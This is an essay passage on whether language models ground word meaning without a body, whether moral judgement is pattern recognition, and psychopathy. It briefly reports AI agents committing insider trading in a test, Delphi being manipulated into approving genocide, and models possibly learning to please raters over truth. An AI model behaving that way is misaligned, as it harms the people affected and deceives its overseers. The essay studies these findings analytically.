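The evidence best supports the learning thesis, especially for skills. Kittens have to move to learn to steer by sight, and people who miss early practice with an arm find it hard to catch up. For knowledge about the world, experience through a particular sense or limb helps with detail and difficult cases, but people can replace much of it with conversation and inference. The storage thesis may describe how many people usually think, but its best-known experiment no longer supports it, and the hard cases count against any version in which having a concept requires a particular sense or limb. None of these experiments directly tests the activity thesis.

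No particular kind of body seems necessary. People born blind reason about colour, and people born without hands understand what hands do. One of Vannuscorps and Caramazza's participants was born without typical arms or legs. But all of these people could act on the world in some way and notice the result, and all grew up among others who talked to them, so we can't infer from these findings what someone would learn without any interaction.

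These findings do suggest that the contact with the world need not be the learner's own. Somebody had to see colours before people could talk about them, but a blind person can learn from that talk without having seen them. A language model trained on the same talk may be in a similar position, though it lacks the touch and hearing that a blind person can connect the words to, and whether its words mean anything is a further question. For skills, the walking kitten differed from the carried one in being able to do something and see what changed. This doesn't obviously require flesh, or even legs. A robot can do it, and so, in a more limited way, can a model that works out the rules of an unfamiliar game by trying the controls.

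## Whether words can have meaning for a system without a body

A model trained only on text has nothing to connect a word to except other words. Many researchers think such a system can't mean anything by its words, however well it uses them.

### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from nothing but a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Every character they look up is defined only by more characters. A person who already speaks another language might be able to decipher the dictionary, so Harnad also described a harder case, mentioned in *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022), in which the learner has no first language.

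The symbols in a computer program mean something to the people who read them. Harnad's symbol grounding problem is the question of how their meaning could be "intrinsic to the system, rather than just parasitic on the meanings in our heads" (quoted in *An Essay concerning machine understanding*, 2024).

A dictionary of four words is enough to show the difficulty:

| Word | Definition |
|---|---|
| foal | young horse |
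| horse | grown foal |
| young | not old |
| old | not young |

Someone who knows none of the four words can't learn them from their definitions, which only lead back to one another. Someone who has met horses and knows what "old" means can work out "young" and then "foal". *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), which Harnad co-wrote, proves that nobody can learn a whole dictionary from its own definitions, because some of them are always circular. According to the paper, people can get the meanings they need to start with through the senses and action, or be born with them. *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013) examines how many words a learner has to know by some other means before definitions can supply the rest. So even this argument requires only some words to get their meaning from outside the dictionary.

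Harnad's own solution was to tie those words to two kinds of sensory representation. One is a copy of the pattern a thing makes on the sense organs, and the other picks out the features that distinguish, for example, horses from cows. He hoped neural networks could supply both.

In the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room argument of 1980, a person who knows no Chinese follows a rule book so well that people outside the room take the answers for a Chinese speaker's. Searle concluded that following a program isn't enough for understanding. He thought adding cameras and microphones would not help, because to the person in the room their signals would be "just more Chinese", a phrase that *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) repeats. The same argument would seem to show that brains don't understand either, since they also receive only pulses from the eyes and ears.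 Searle answered that brains have causal powers that programs lack. But then a machine fails to understand because of what it is made of or how it works, and giving it a body would not solve the problem.

### An octopus on the telegraph line

The best-known application of Harnad's problem to language models comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it notices which signals tend to follow which, and eventually it cuts the cable and answers one of the castaways itself. The argument has five premises and a conclusion:

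1. The octopus has access only to form, meaning the signals and the patterns in which they occur.
2. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language, namely what a speaker intends to communicate.
3. Nobody can learn that relation from form alone.
4. So the octopus doesn't learn what the messages mean, however well it predicts them.
5. A language model trained only on text is in the same position as the octopus.
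6. So it doesn't learn meaning either.

Bender and Koller also expected the castaway to discover the octopus's deception. If he asked how to build a coconut catapult, the octopus would not know what to say about objects it had never come across. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) object in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that language models often give plausible answers to such questions. Bender and Koller's prediction failed, but their main argument doesn't depend on it, because none of the argument's premises requires the octopus to perform badly.

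The fifth premise no longer fits most models in use, because they have also learned from people's ratings of their answers, and often from images. A defender can reply that the premise still fits a model in its first stage of training. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still treats text as ungrounded, for the reason Harnad gave.

The third premise matters most, and it has two readings. It is false if it means that form carries no information about the world, because the way people arrange words depends partly on how things are. For example, people mention "red" and "orange" together more often than they would if the two colours looked nothing alike, and they usually describe events in the order they happened.

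Networks can recover some of this. In 2021, Abdou and colleagues found that the arrangement of colour words inside language models corresponds to CIELAB, a map of colours on which distance reflects how different two colours look. The next year, Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few colour names with their computer codes, such as [255, 0, 0] for red, and asked for the codes of other colours. The model did well, though it may have memorised some of the answers, since many lists of colours and their codes are online.

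Patel and Pavlick's test with directions is harder to explain by memory. They made small maps out of text characters and gave GPT-3 examples of which positions counted as "left" or "north". The model could apply the words to new maps, even when the researchers had rotated all the directions so that the usual meanings were wrong. Another group compared 12 models trained only on text with 14 trained only on images. A fairly simple formula could translate between the text and image models' inner representations, which were more similar in larger models. Coelho Mollo and Millière report all of these results as evidence that text carries much of the world's structure.

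The other reading of the third premise is that form can reveal structure but can't determine which things the words stand for. This is much more plausible. Suppose the octopus learns that north, east, south and west follow one another around a circle. If it turned the circle by a quarter, so that "north" meant east, all of these relations would still hold. A message that the sun rises in the east would rule out the quarter turn only if the octopus already knew what "sun" and "rises" stand for.

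Even so, very little extra information may be needed. In Patel and Pavlick's tests, a few examples connected a whole set of words to positions on a map, much as someone who knows "horse" and "old" can work out the other two words in the dictionary. But the positions were themselves text, so although the tests show how the connection could be made, they don't show that GPT-3's words were connected to real directions.

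### What fixes what a word is about

Language models work with lists of numbers, or vectors, rather than the symbols Harnad had in mind. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the same problem arises for vectors, and that people discussing it use "grounding" for at least five different things:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and what it is about | "Dog" and actual dogs |
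| Sensorimotor | A word and representations for sensing or moving | "Dog" and a stored image of a dog |
| Relational | A word and other words | "Dog", "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | Two speakers' understanding of a word | Two people check that they mean the same animal |
| Epistemic | A word and a store of information | "Dog" and a database of facts about dogs |

They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other kinds of grounding connect one representation to another. A stored image of a dog, for example, is also a representation, and something has to make it an image of a dog. Harnad's solution is incomplete for the same reason.

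Drawing on philosophical theories of mental representation, they give two conditions for referential grounding. First, the representation must carry information about the thing through a causal link, as smoke does about fire. Second, it must have a history of learning or selection that gave it a function it can fail to perform. Smoke has no such function, so it can't misrepresent fire. Some nerve cells in the visual system, however, evolved to detect edges, and if one fires when there is no edge, it misrepresents the scene.

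For language models, the causal link runs through the people who wrote the text. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but we can think and talk about it because other people have told us about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard a language model as one more link in this chain. Chalmers makes a similar point with an imaginary being that takes in language but has no other senses. The name "Obama" appears in what it reads partly because of things Obama did, so when the being uses the name, it can refer to him. If this is right, the octopus's "coconut" may refer to coconuts, since the castaways have dealt with coconuts and the octopus got the word from them.

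But inheriting a word can't be enough for reference. A photocopier also passes on the name "Obama", and nobody thinks it refers to anyone. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training on human ratings supplies the missing condition. Raters reward truthful answers, so the model acquires the function of producing statements that fit the facts. When it produces a false one, it fails by a standard established in its training, even if no reader notices.

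But a rater can reward only what *seems* true, so one could equally say that the model's job is to please raters. Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument depends on what the training was for, and the fact that training also makes models more accurate doesn't settle that, because approval and truth usually go together. Their case is stronger where opinion doesn't decide what counts as correct. They mention a network trained only on written records of moves in the board game Othello. It appears to have developed an inner representation of the board, which helps it predict legal moves, and the rules of the game determine whether a move is legal. They suggest more tentatively that a model might acquire a standard of correctness like this just by learning to predict text.

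### Why images and robots don't settle it

If this account is right, a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for words to be about things. In the SayCan project, a language model broke requests such as "bring me an apple" into steps that a robot could carry out. But the robot's successes and failures never changed the language model, so being connected to the robot taught it nothing about apples. In 2020, Hill and colleagues trained an artificial agent in a virtual room. When the agent looked at an unfamiliar object, it received a text such as "This is a dax", and it was later rewarded for picking up the right object. Coelho Mollo and Millière have little doubt that the agent's words were about the objects in that room, though both the objects and its body were virtual.

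They are less convincing about CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with captions. They think nothing in that training gave CLIP a standard that depends on the world, but the training penalised it for pairing a picture of a dog with the wrong caption. That standard seems at least as close to real dogs as raters' opinions of a sentence about dogs.

*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises a more basic objection by asking what we gain from referential grounding if it isn't evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière do distinguish grounding from understanding. A nerve cell can represent an edge without understanding anything about edges, and they say the same may be true of a language model's representations. So even if they are right that the model's words are about something, they haven't shown that the model understands them.

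Chalmers thinks his imaginary language user could learn history, mathematics and science from what others told it, but would only partly understand concepts such as *red*, *painful* and *walking*. It would be much like Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When Mary leaves the room and sees red, she has a new experience and perhaps gains a new concept. But Chalmers suspects that if she were a perfect reasoner, seeing red wouldn't let her answer any question she couldn't answer before.

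He sees a hint of this in GPT-4, which scored similarly on law exams and other standardised tests whether or not it could process images. This is weak evidence, since very little in a law exam depends on knowing how things look or feel. A better test would directly cover what people see, touch and do.

### Ratings for flowers

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini rate about 4,400 English words, using the same questions thousands of people had already answered. Some questions were about features such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Others were about how much people experience what a word refers to through each of six senses, or through actions with each of five parts of the body. For example, people had rated how much they experience a flower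 by smelling it, or through actions with their torso.

They then checked whether each model agreed with individual people about as well as those people agreed with one another. The table gives the number of comparisons in which they found no evidence that the model did worse:

| Type of feature | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Not directly sensory or motor | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Sensory | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
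| Motor | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.93 for pleasantness, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for actions with the hands and arms. So text supplies much of what people know about touch and movement, but less than it supplies about pleasantness. Xu and colleagues suggest that people may describe movements less often, or that knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body.

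To study the effect of images, Xu and colleagues compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, which had trained only on text. GPT-4 improved most on the features most closely connected with vision in people's ratings. The strength of that connection explained about 70% of the variation in improvement across the 18 features. For Gemini and PaLM, it explained 26%. These results are what we would expect if images helped, but GPT-4 also differs from GPT-3.5 in other ways, and the companies don't publish enough about their training to separate the causes. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a text model, did about as well as GPT-4, so better training on text may account for some of the improvement they attribute to images.

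The wording of the questions affects what the results can show. When the researchers asked ChatGPT how much it experienced something through the senses, it kept replying that it had no body, so they asked how much *human beings* experience it. A high score therefore means that a model can predict what people say about their experience. A model could do this perfectly without ever having smelled a flower, and a person with no sense of smell might do it badly but still understand flowers well in other ways.

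### Knowing and volunteering

The models in that study are now old. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, mainly on abstract words. In one experiment, the models listed four properties or situations that came to mind for each of 293 words, such as "justice". The researchers sorted the answers into four types: sensing and moving, emotions and inner states, social matters, and verbal associations. Then they compared how often people and models gave each type of answer for each word.

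The best model's responses correlated with people's at only about 0.37, while those of two groups of people would have correlated at about 0.97. The models gave far more verbal associations than people did, and far fewer emotions and inner states. Larger models did no better. The people used German versions of the words, which could have affected the comparison, but a second experiment with different words gave a similar result.

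When the researchers instead asked for ratings of 751 nouns on 14 named features, including colour, touch, emotion and morality, the best model reached about 0.76, compared with about 0.89 for people. Larger models did better on this task. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that the models have much of the relevant knowledge but don't use it as people do when answering freely. The free answers may also partly reflect training to be helpful, since a model trained to explain words tends to give something like a definition. But if "funeral" makes a person think first of a cold church and an aunt crying, while a model produces "burial" and "ceremony", the word has different associations for each, even if both could answer any question about funerals.

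### Video and movement

Film and robot control could give a model information that writers leave out. Hardly anyone writes down how far a sponge gives under a thumb, or how a full cup feels just before it spills. Chalmers thinks a sufficiently powerful model given all the information from images as text would answer questions in words as well as one given the images themselves. That may be right in principle, but nobody has written most of this text.

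Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an extreme version of training on recordings. Implants record everything that millions of people see, hear, feel and do from birth, and a network learns to predict what comes next. They expect the network would know far more about the structure of the world than a language model, and might speak more coherently. But like the carried kitten, it would learn only from movements it didn't control. A robot that tries things and learns from the results might therefore learn something this network can't.

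To test this, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on the same text, give one of them film and another control of a robot, and then ask about physical situations that the text doesn't cover. Comparing a new robot model with an old language model would repeat the difficulty with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. It would also matter whether the questions were in words or required an action. Chalmers mentions research suggesting that a text model's representations need only brief further training before they can guide a body. If so, text would provide a good start on physical skill, but the model would still need the extra training.

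### Understanding that better answers can't show

If a model eventually did as well as people on every such test, in words and in action, it would be hard to argue that it lacked information about flowers or that its word "flower" had nothing to do with them. One could still doubt that it knew what a flower smells like. Knowing that requires experience, and good answers are poor evidence of experience in a system that has learned from people's descriptions of their own experiences.

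How much is missing from a model's understanding then depends on the word. Nothing obvious is missing for "and" or "therefore", because their meaning consists almost entirely of their relations to other words, but a great deal may be missing for "red". "Painful" is a harder case, since a system could know exactly what hurts people, how badly and for how long, and could use all of this to decide what one ought to do, without knowing what pain is like.

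The other remaining dispute is about intention. Bender and Koller's second premise makes meaning depend on what a speaker intends to communicate. A castaway who asks for coconuts wants them, but the octopus can send the same message without wanting any, and so can a language model. This seems to be a difference in what they want rather than in what they understand. An interpreter at a trade negotiation can understand a request for coconuts without wanting any.

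## Moral judgement as the recognition of patterns

The third of the five premises is that people class an act as wrong because it is like other acts they class as wrong. The philosopher Paul Churchland (2015) gives the most detailed defence of this idea in *Rules*. He thinks telling right from wrong is a skill, much like seeing that someone is angry, and that philosophers have been mistaken to look for its basis in rules.

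### From faces to thefts

Churchland begins with a toy neural network that recognises emotions in pictures of faces. Its first layer has 4,096 cells, each registering the brightness of one part of the picture. Each cell connects to all 80 cells in a middle layer, which makes 327,680 connections. The middle layer feeds five final cells, one for each emotion. Training adjusts the connection weights until the network responds only to the parts of a face that express emotion, mostly the mouth and eyebrows.

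The 80 numbers in the middle layer work like coordinates on a map, so two faces that produce similar numbers are close together even if the pictures differ in most other ways. After training, happy faces end up in one region and angry faces in another, and the centre of each region is a prototype. In his view, moral education gradually builds a map like this for social situations, with lying near cheating and both far from kindness.

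He gives the example of a child at school who sees a classmate, Johnny, slip a banana out of the lunch bag next to Michael. The child takes this for theft. Suppose her map has only two dimensions, each running from 0 to 1: how secretive an act is, and how likely it is that the thing taken belongs to someone else. Theft is at (1, 1). Taking back one's own property is at (0.5, 0), because people may do it openly or secretly. The act she sees is at (1, 0.9). Then she learns that Michael had stolen the banana from Johnny earlier, and the same act moves to (1, 0).

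| | Distance from "theft" | Distance from "taking back one's own" |
|---|---|---|
| What the child first sees | 0.10 | 1.03 |
| After she hears about Michael | 1.00 | 0.50 |

These numbers are only an illustration, but they show how one new fact can change the nearest prototype, and with it the judgement.

A prototype also brings expectations. If this is theft, Michael will be upset, there will probably be a row, and someone ought to step in. Churchland explains moral error as the use of the wrong prototype. A child who makes this mistake gets all of these expectations wrong and may scold the boy who was robbed. Churchland thinks people correct such errors when events keep failing to fit the prototype and they switch, often quite suddenly, to one that fits better.

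He explains moral disagreement as a contest between rival prototypes. In the dispute over abortion, one side sees the early foetus as a "mindless clutch of cells" and the other as an "innocent and defenseless person". Each side points out similarities that might get the other to see the case its way. Both can cite rules, but this rarely settles anything because they disagree about what the rules apply to.

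This describes many moral arguments well, but rules matter more in the abortion debate than he allows. Whether the foetus is a person matters so much only because both sides accept that it is wrong to kill innocent people. People can also argue about abortion without disputing how to classify the foetus. In 1971, Judith Jarvis Thomson granted for the sake of argument that it is a person. She then asked her readers to imagine waking up connected to a violinist who needs their kidneys for nine months. If they may disconnect themselves, she argued, a right to life doesn't include a right to use someone else's body. Her conclusion is a principle, though she reached it by comparing cases, as he would expect.

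### Skill without stated rules

Churchland has several arguments against basing morality on rules. An adult chimpanzee will scold a young one that steals food from an infant, and may give the food back, although chimpanzees have no language in which to state a rule. Churchland's Aunt Betty lost her language in a stroke, but she could still comfort crying children and share out pastries fairly. Nobody could play basketball well by memorising 10,000 rules, because the relevant one would never come to mind in time.

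These examples are strong evidence that people don't work from a list of sentences, but much weaker evidence against rules that people follow but can't state. Most English speakers say "big red ball" and not "red big ball", and few could explain why. The argument from speed also has a gap, because it holds only if a brain has to go through its rules one at a time, but the digit matcher whose weights had become 0, 0 and 1 followed its rule in a single step.

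Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus reached a view like Churchland's by studying how people acquire skills. In the early 1990s they argued that ethical expertise develops in stages, as expertise in driving or chess does. A learner starts with simple rules such as "never lie", picks up exceptions, and relies more and more on experience. The expert sees what a situation calls for and tells the truth or lies without consulting a rule. The brothers were arguing against the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who considered reasoning from universal principles the highest stage of moral development. They thought experts need principles mainly when a situation is unfamiliar or their intuitions fail.

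Many people go to someone like this for advice. But expertise depends on feedback, and people don't reliably get feedback on their moral judgements. A chess player who misjudges positions will lose games, but a manager who humiliates shy colleagues may never find out that he has hurt them, especially if they are all afraid to complain. He could be as confident and at ease as an ethical expert without being one.

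### Rules that people can't state

The legal scholar John Mikhail thinks people have a moral grammar, which they use much as speakers use the grammar of their language. His main evidence is how people judge the trolley problem. Suppose a runaway train is about to kill five people. Most people think a bystander may turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. But they think he must not push a large man off a footbridge to stop it, although one person dies and five live in both cases. Few can give a principle that explains both answers.

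According to Mikhail, the mind automatically works out the structure of an act, including its goal, means and side effects, and then applies rules to that structure. One rule forbids deliberately harming someone's body without consent. Another, the principle of double effect, can permit a harm that the person acting foresees as a side effect but does not intend as a means.

A 2007 study by Marc Hauser, Mikhail and others included two cases that look almost the same. In each, someone can turn the train onto a loop of track with a man on it. In the first case the man's weight will stop the train, so his death is part of the means. In the second, a heavy object behind him will stop it, so his death is a side effect. About 56% of participants thought it permissible to turn the train in the first case, and about 72% in the second. A matcher that relied on surface features should have treated the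 two alike. People's judgements therefore seem to depend partly on the role the man plays, and representing that role takes the sort of structure that Fodor and Pylyshyn emphasised. But if people strictly applied a rule against using someone as a means, their answers to the two cases should have differed far more.

Mikhail suspects that much of the grammar is innate, since children draw fine moral distinctions that nobody seems to teach them. The philosopher Shaun Nichols argues that people could instead learn the rules from evidence, by sound statistical reasoning. Suppose a child hears of three forbidden acts, and in all three somebody *did* harm instead of merely letting it happen. If the rule covers only doing harm, every example has to be of this kind. If the rule covers both, and examples of the two are equally common, the probability of hearing three in a row about doing harm is

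(1/2)³ = 1/8

The examples therefore favour the narrow rule by eight to one, and ten examples would favour it by about a thousand to one. This would explain why many people think killing is worse than letting die, even if no one ever told them so. In experiments with invented rules, Nichols and his colleagues found that adults drew conclusions of this kind. They were more likely to extend a rule to letting something happen if the sample violations included some cases of letting it happen.

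Nichols's learner starts with examples, as the face-reading network does, but ends up with a rule. So even if people learn morality entirely from cases, they may not judge new cases by their likeness to old ones. A weakness of his account is that it assumes the learner can already think of both rules and compare them.

### Could anyone learn a word with no pattern behind it?

Moral particularists such as Jonathan Dancy think that no finite set of principles determines what is right. For example, keeping a promise usually counts in favour of an act, but it may count for nothing if the promise was to do something terrible. On a strong version of the view, wrong acts share no descriptive feature that could explain why they are all wrong.

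Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued in 2000 that this can't be true, because people learn to use the word "wrong". Their argument, which Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, sets out in order to criticise it, goes roughly like this:

1. People learn moral words from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases.
2. They could not do this unless the things a word applies to had something in common for them to pick up.
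3. So there is a descriptive pattern in the acts that people rightly call wrong, even if it is very complicated.

The pattern need not be a single feature. Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that games share only a network of overlapping similarities. Jackson, Pettit and Smith answer that every game may still have at least one feature from some list, and that having "this or that or the other" is also a pattern.

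Tsu offers several replies for the particularist. One uses the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's work on prototypes. People recognise a robin as a bird faster than they recognise a penguin, which suggests that they have learned what typical birds are like rather than a feature that all birds share. They could learn "wrong" from typical wrongs in the same way. Another reply comes from the philosopher John McDowell, who thought that the acts might be united by our responses to them. People who share a way of life respond alike to certain acts, whether or not those acts are alike in themselves. Tsu's example is an ageing man who puts on colourful clothes and dances for his elderly parents. A Chinese person would recognise this as filial piety, but a foreigner could watch the dance many times without seeing why.

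Anyone who gives the reply from prototypes accepts most of what Jackson, Pettit and Smith argued for. If people judge acts by their distance from prototypes, then an act's description determines the verdict through something stored in a finite brain. That is a pattern, even if nobody could write it down as a moral code. Similarly, a trained network's weights determine its answer to every case, but nobody could read a principle off 327,680 weights. So particularists may be right that we will never have a complete list of moral principles, but it doesn't follow that there is no pattern to learn. McDowell's reply holds up better. If it is right, a network that learns from people's verdicts might be learning only how people respond.

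In 2006, the philosopher Marcello Guarini trained a small network on moral cases without giving it any principles. Each case described someone who killed another person or let them die, along with details such as the motive, and came with a verdict of acceptable or unacceptable. The network could then classify many new cases sensibly. This supports Dancy's suggestion that networks might show how to learn morality without principles. But people also revise their verdicts. Someone who objects to contraception because it is unnatural may have to explain why she accepts spectacles, and if she can't, she may give up one view or the other. Guarini concluded that principles best explain such revisions. His network also had an easier task than a person does, because he had already chosen which facts about each case to include.

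### How closely language models match people

Researchers have since trained much larger networks on moral verdicts. In 2021, a team at the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a model trained on about 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations. Its verdicts matched people's on about 92% of new examples. It classed killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as acceptable, and killing one to please a child as wrong. But people who tried the public version found that it would class genocide as acceptable if they added that this made everybody happy. In 2023, Danica Dillion and her colleagues reported that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 scenarios had a correlation of 0.95 with people's average ratings, although nobody had trained it specifically for the task. The correlation is less impressive if the set includes many easy cases, because being able to tell murder from helping a neighbour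 would then be enough to produce most of it.

Models now do well as advisers too. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* compares them with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the Ethicist column. The philosopher Joshua May told UAB Reporter (2026) that recent studies have found that many people prefer an AI's moral reasoning to the column's.

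May doesn't think this makes the models moral experts. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, he, Julia Haas and others, several of them from Google DeepMind, distinguish moral performance from moral competence. A system performs well if it gives appropriate answers, but it is competent only if it gives them because of morally relevant considerations. For example, lying to one's husband is usually wrong but may be fine if the lie is about his surprise party, so a competent judge should take the party into account but ignore whether the lie was told on a Monday or a Tuesday. Testers need to change both kinds of detail, because a system that called every lie wrong would pass a test that changed only the day. Haas and her colleagues also want tests to use unfamiliar questions, since models have probably trained on the published ones and on what people wrote about them.

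### Changing what shouldn't matter

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tests how stable models' verdicts are, using 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask who was in the wrong. One model rewrote the stories in various ways, and four others gave verdicts. Small edits, such as changing the weather or leaving out a sentence, changed 7.5% of the verdicts. This is hardly more than noise, because the models gave a different verdict in 4% to 13% of cases even when the story stayed the same. Retelling a story from a different point of view, such as the third person, changed 24.3% of the verdicts.

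Some of those changes may be reasonable. Someone who tells their own story has an interest in the verdict, and a sensible judge might allow for that. The models' responses to some of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's other additions may be reasonable too. For example, when the narrator confessed to having reacted this way before, the models tended to blame the narrator more, as many people would.

The effect of the instructions is much harder to defend. In one comparison, two sets of instructions both required a verdict in a fixed format but differed in details such as whether the model had to explain itself first. The verdicts agreed only 67.6% of the time. Agreement would probably be higher for a typical set of quarrels, because this comparison used equal numbers of each kind of verdict and so included an unusually large share of stories in which nobody was to blame, where verdicts changed most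 easily. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, which uses dilemmas about a driverless car with failed brakes, also describes models as brittle and inconsistent when values conflict.

People are inconsistent too. In 2012, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported that the order in which professional philosophers read trolley problems and similar cases affected their judgements about as much as it affected other people's. So an inconsistent model may still judge much as people do.

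In some models, the effects are too large to excuse like this. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) reports on a test in which models acting as agents could engage in insider trading. Morally irrelevant changes, such as different wording or different names for the software tools, moved one small model's rate of violations by up to 71.3 percentage points. Three other models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, committed no violations in 27,000 trials. They may recognise insider trading as wrong however someone describes it, or they may have learned to refuse this particular scenario, since it is a published one. A new scenario with the same temptation would help to decide between these explanations. All the models in this test and in the Reddit test date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

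*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) looks at models' reasoning instead of their verdicts. People wrote criteria for what a good analysis of each of 1,000 cases would mention, and the models' answers did not score very well. But when models have to write the criteria themselves, they come closer to the human criteria than in their ordinary answers. Similarly, Chlapanis and colleagues found that models had more knowledge of words such as "justice" than their unprompted answers showed. These results suggest that low scores partly reflect how researchers ask.

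### What people judge and what is right

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar point out in *Beyond Verdicts* that most tests of this kind mainly measure whether a model can match human judgements. Even a perfect match would show only what people judge, and people can be wrong. If someone in 1800 had trained a network on the verdicts of slave owners, it might have scored 100% on the measure that gave Delphi 92% by agreeing with them about every new case, including that it was right to return a runaway.

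It also matters whose judgements a model has learned. Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* that models tend to overestimate the moral concerns of people in Western countries and underestimate those of people elsewhere. Better data could correct that error, but it could not correct the slave owners' network, because that network would already reproduce its owners' views accurately.

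Churchland knows that a description of how brains judge doesn't tell us what is right. He argues that people learn what is right the way they learn science, through a long and often painful process of correction by experience. Societies live by certain prototypes, find out what goes wrong, and revise the prototypes. He compares legislatures and courts, with their stores of precedent, to scientific institutions that outlive their members. Since he sees no difference between the brain processes behind moral and scientific thinking, he concludes that moral progress is as possible as scientific progress.

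A network can learn from its errors only if something supplies the correct answer. For the face-reading network, the correct answer is how the person in the picture feels. In morality, it is harder to say what the correct answer is. It might be other people's verdicts, but then learners will inherit their community's mistakes. He says that children who grow up in brutal surroundings can learn twisted prototypes very well, and he calls these prototypes dysfunctional because they fail in society at large. By that test, nothing would be wrong with prototypes that suited a cruel society perfectly.

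The consequences of living by a judgement are a better source of correction, because they can contradict what nearly everyone thinks. A popular law may turn out to ruin thousands of families. But people will see this as an error only if they already think that ruin is bad and that those families matter. Slavery lasted for centuries even though slave owners had evidence of suffering in front of them every day.

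A defender could reply that science also relies on standards that no experiment supplies, such as preferring a theory that fits more of the observations. It does, but scientists who disagree about a theory can usually agree on what the instrument read, whereas slaves and their owners disagreed about whose experience was evidence. His answer is tolerant institutions, which he values because they let societies compare different ways of living and criticise their own. They do help, as when former slaves published accounts of their lives and many readers changed their minds.

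Comparing cases has probably also corrected many moral views, even without an outside source of correct answers. A slave owner who would think it monstrous for anyone to seize and sell his own child has to explain why it is acceptable to sell someone else's. Guarini thought this kind of reconsideration required principles. But it can't persuade an owner who consistently holds that only people like himself matter.

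Correction by experience therefore explains how moral judgement can improve among people who already care about enough of the right things. Suffering corrects a judgement only if someone takes it as a sign that something has gone wrong, and a person can be very good at recognising cruelty without minding it. Correction by experience doesn't explain what makes some things the right ones to care about, and neither do rules. Mikhail's grammar describes what people find permissible, and someone who reasons exactly as Nichols describes will learn bad rules from a bad community. The objection is a reason not to treat a model's agreement with us as proof that the model is right, but it is not a reason to doubt that people judge by recognising patterns.

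## What feeling and vulnerability add to moral concern

Someone who recognises cruelty without minding it has moral judgement but lacks moral concern. The fourth of the five premises is that concern comes from being vulnerable and mortal. Injury and death may matter in different ways, so this paragraph considers only injury. The premise then implies that a being that could not be hurt might recognise wrong acts, perhaps as accurately as anyone, but could not care about them.

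"Hurt" can mean damage or suffering. A teacup can be damaged but doesn't care about anything, so any plausible version of the claim has to involve feeling. People might need bodily feeling to learn concern as children. That would be false if someone who had never felt anything still came to care about others. They might instead need it to go on having concern as adults, which would be false if someone lost all feeling and still cared. Or they might need it only to act on a concern they would have anyway, which would be false if that person also went on helping. No such people exist, because everyone alive has some bodily feeling, but some people lack part of it or respond to other people's suffering in unusual ways.

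### Offenders who know what is wrong

Psychopathy is a personality disorder marked by callousness, manipulation, and a lack of guilt and empathy. People with psychopathy can be hurt and die like everyone else, so being vulnerable is not enough to make someone care about others, though it could still be necessary.

Whether people with psychopathy make normal moral judgments is more disputed. Many studies test this by asking whether a wrong act would become acceptable if someone in authority allowed it. As *Psychopaths and blame* explains, children as young as three say that talking in class would be fine if the teacher permitted it, but that pulling hair would not. In the 1990s, the psychologist James Blair gave this test to a small group of people with psychopathy, who tended to say that none of the acts would be acceptable, even with permission. One explanation is that they felt nothing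 for victims, so they couldn't see how acts like pulling hair differed from acts like talking in class. Another is that they were offenders who condemned everything because they wanted to seem reformed.

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, removed that temptation by having 109 imprisoned offenders with varying degrees of psychopathy divide the acts between the two classes, so nobody could do well by condemning all of them. An offender's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he did, but intelligence and some components of the score did.

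Passing this test requires knowing what other people consider wrong. An atheist can know in the same way which foods a religion forbids. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study that separated people's own moral judgments from their knowledge of society's by asking some participants whether they found an act acceptable and others whether society would. The results suggested that psychopathy affects both answers.

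The effect on judgement seems to be small, however. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2018), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 sets of results from 4,376 people and found a weak but statistically reliable link between psychopathy and abnormal moral judgement. Another paper's main finding is its title, *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*. The tests may partly explain why the effect is so small. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that standard dilemmas test abstract principles, which someone can apply without any feeling for what it is like to be frightened. Even so, we would expect a much larger effect if people had to care about victims to judge what others may do to them.

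### Losing feeling late and early

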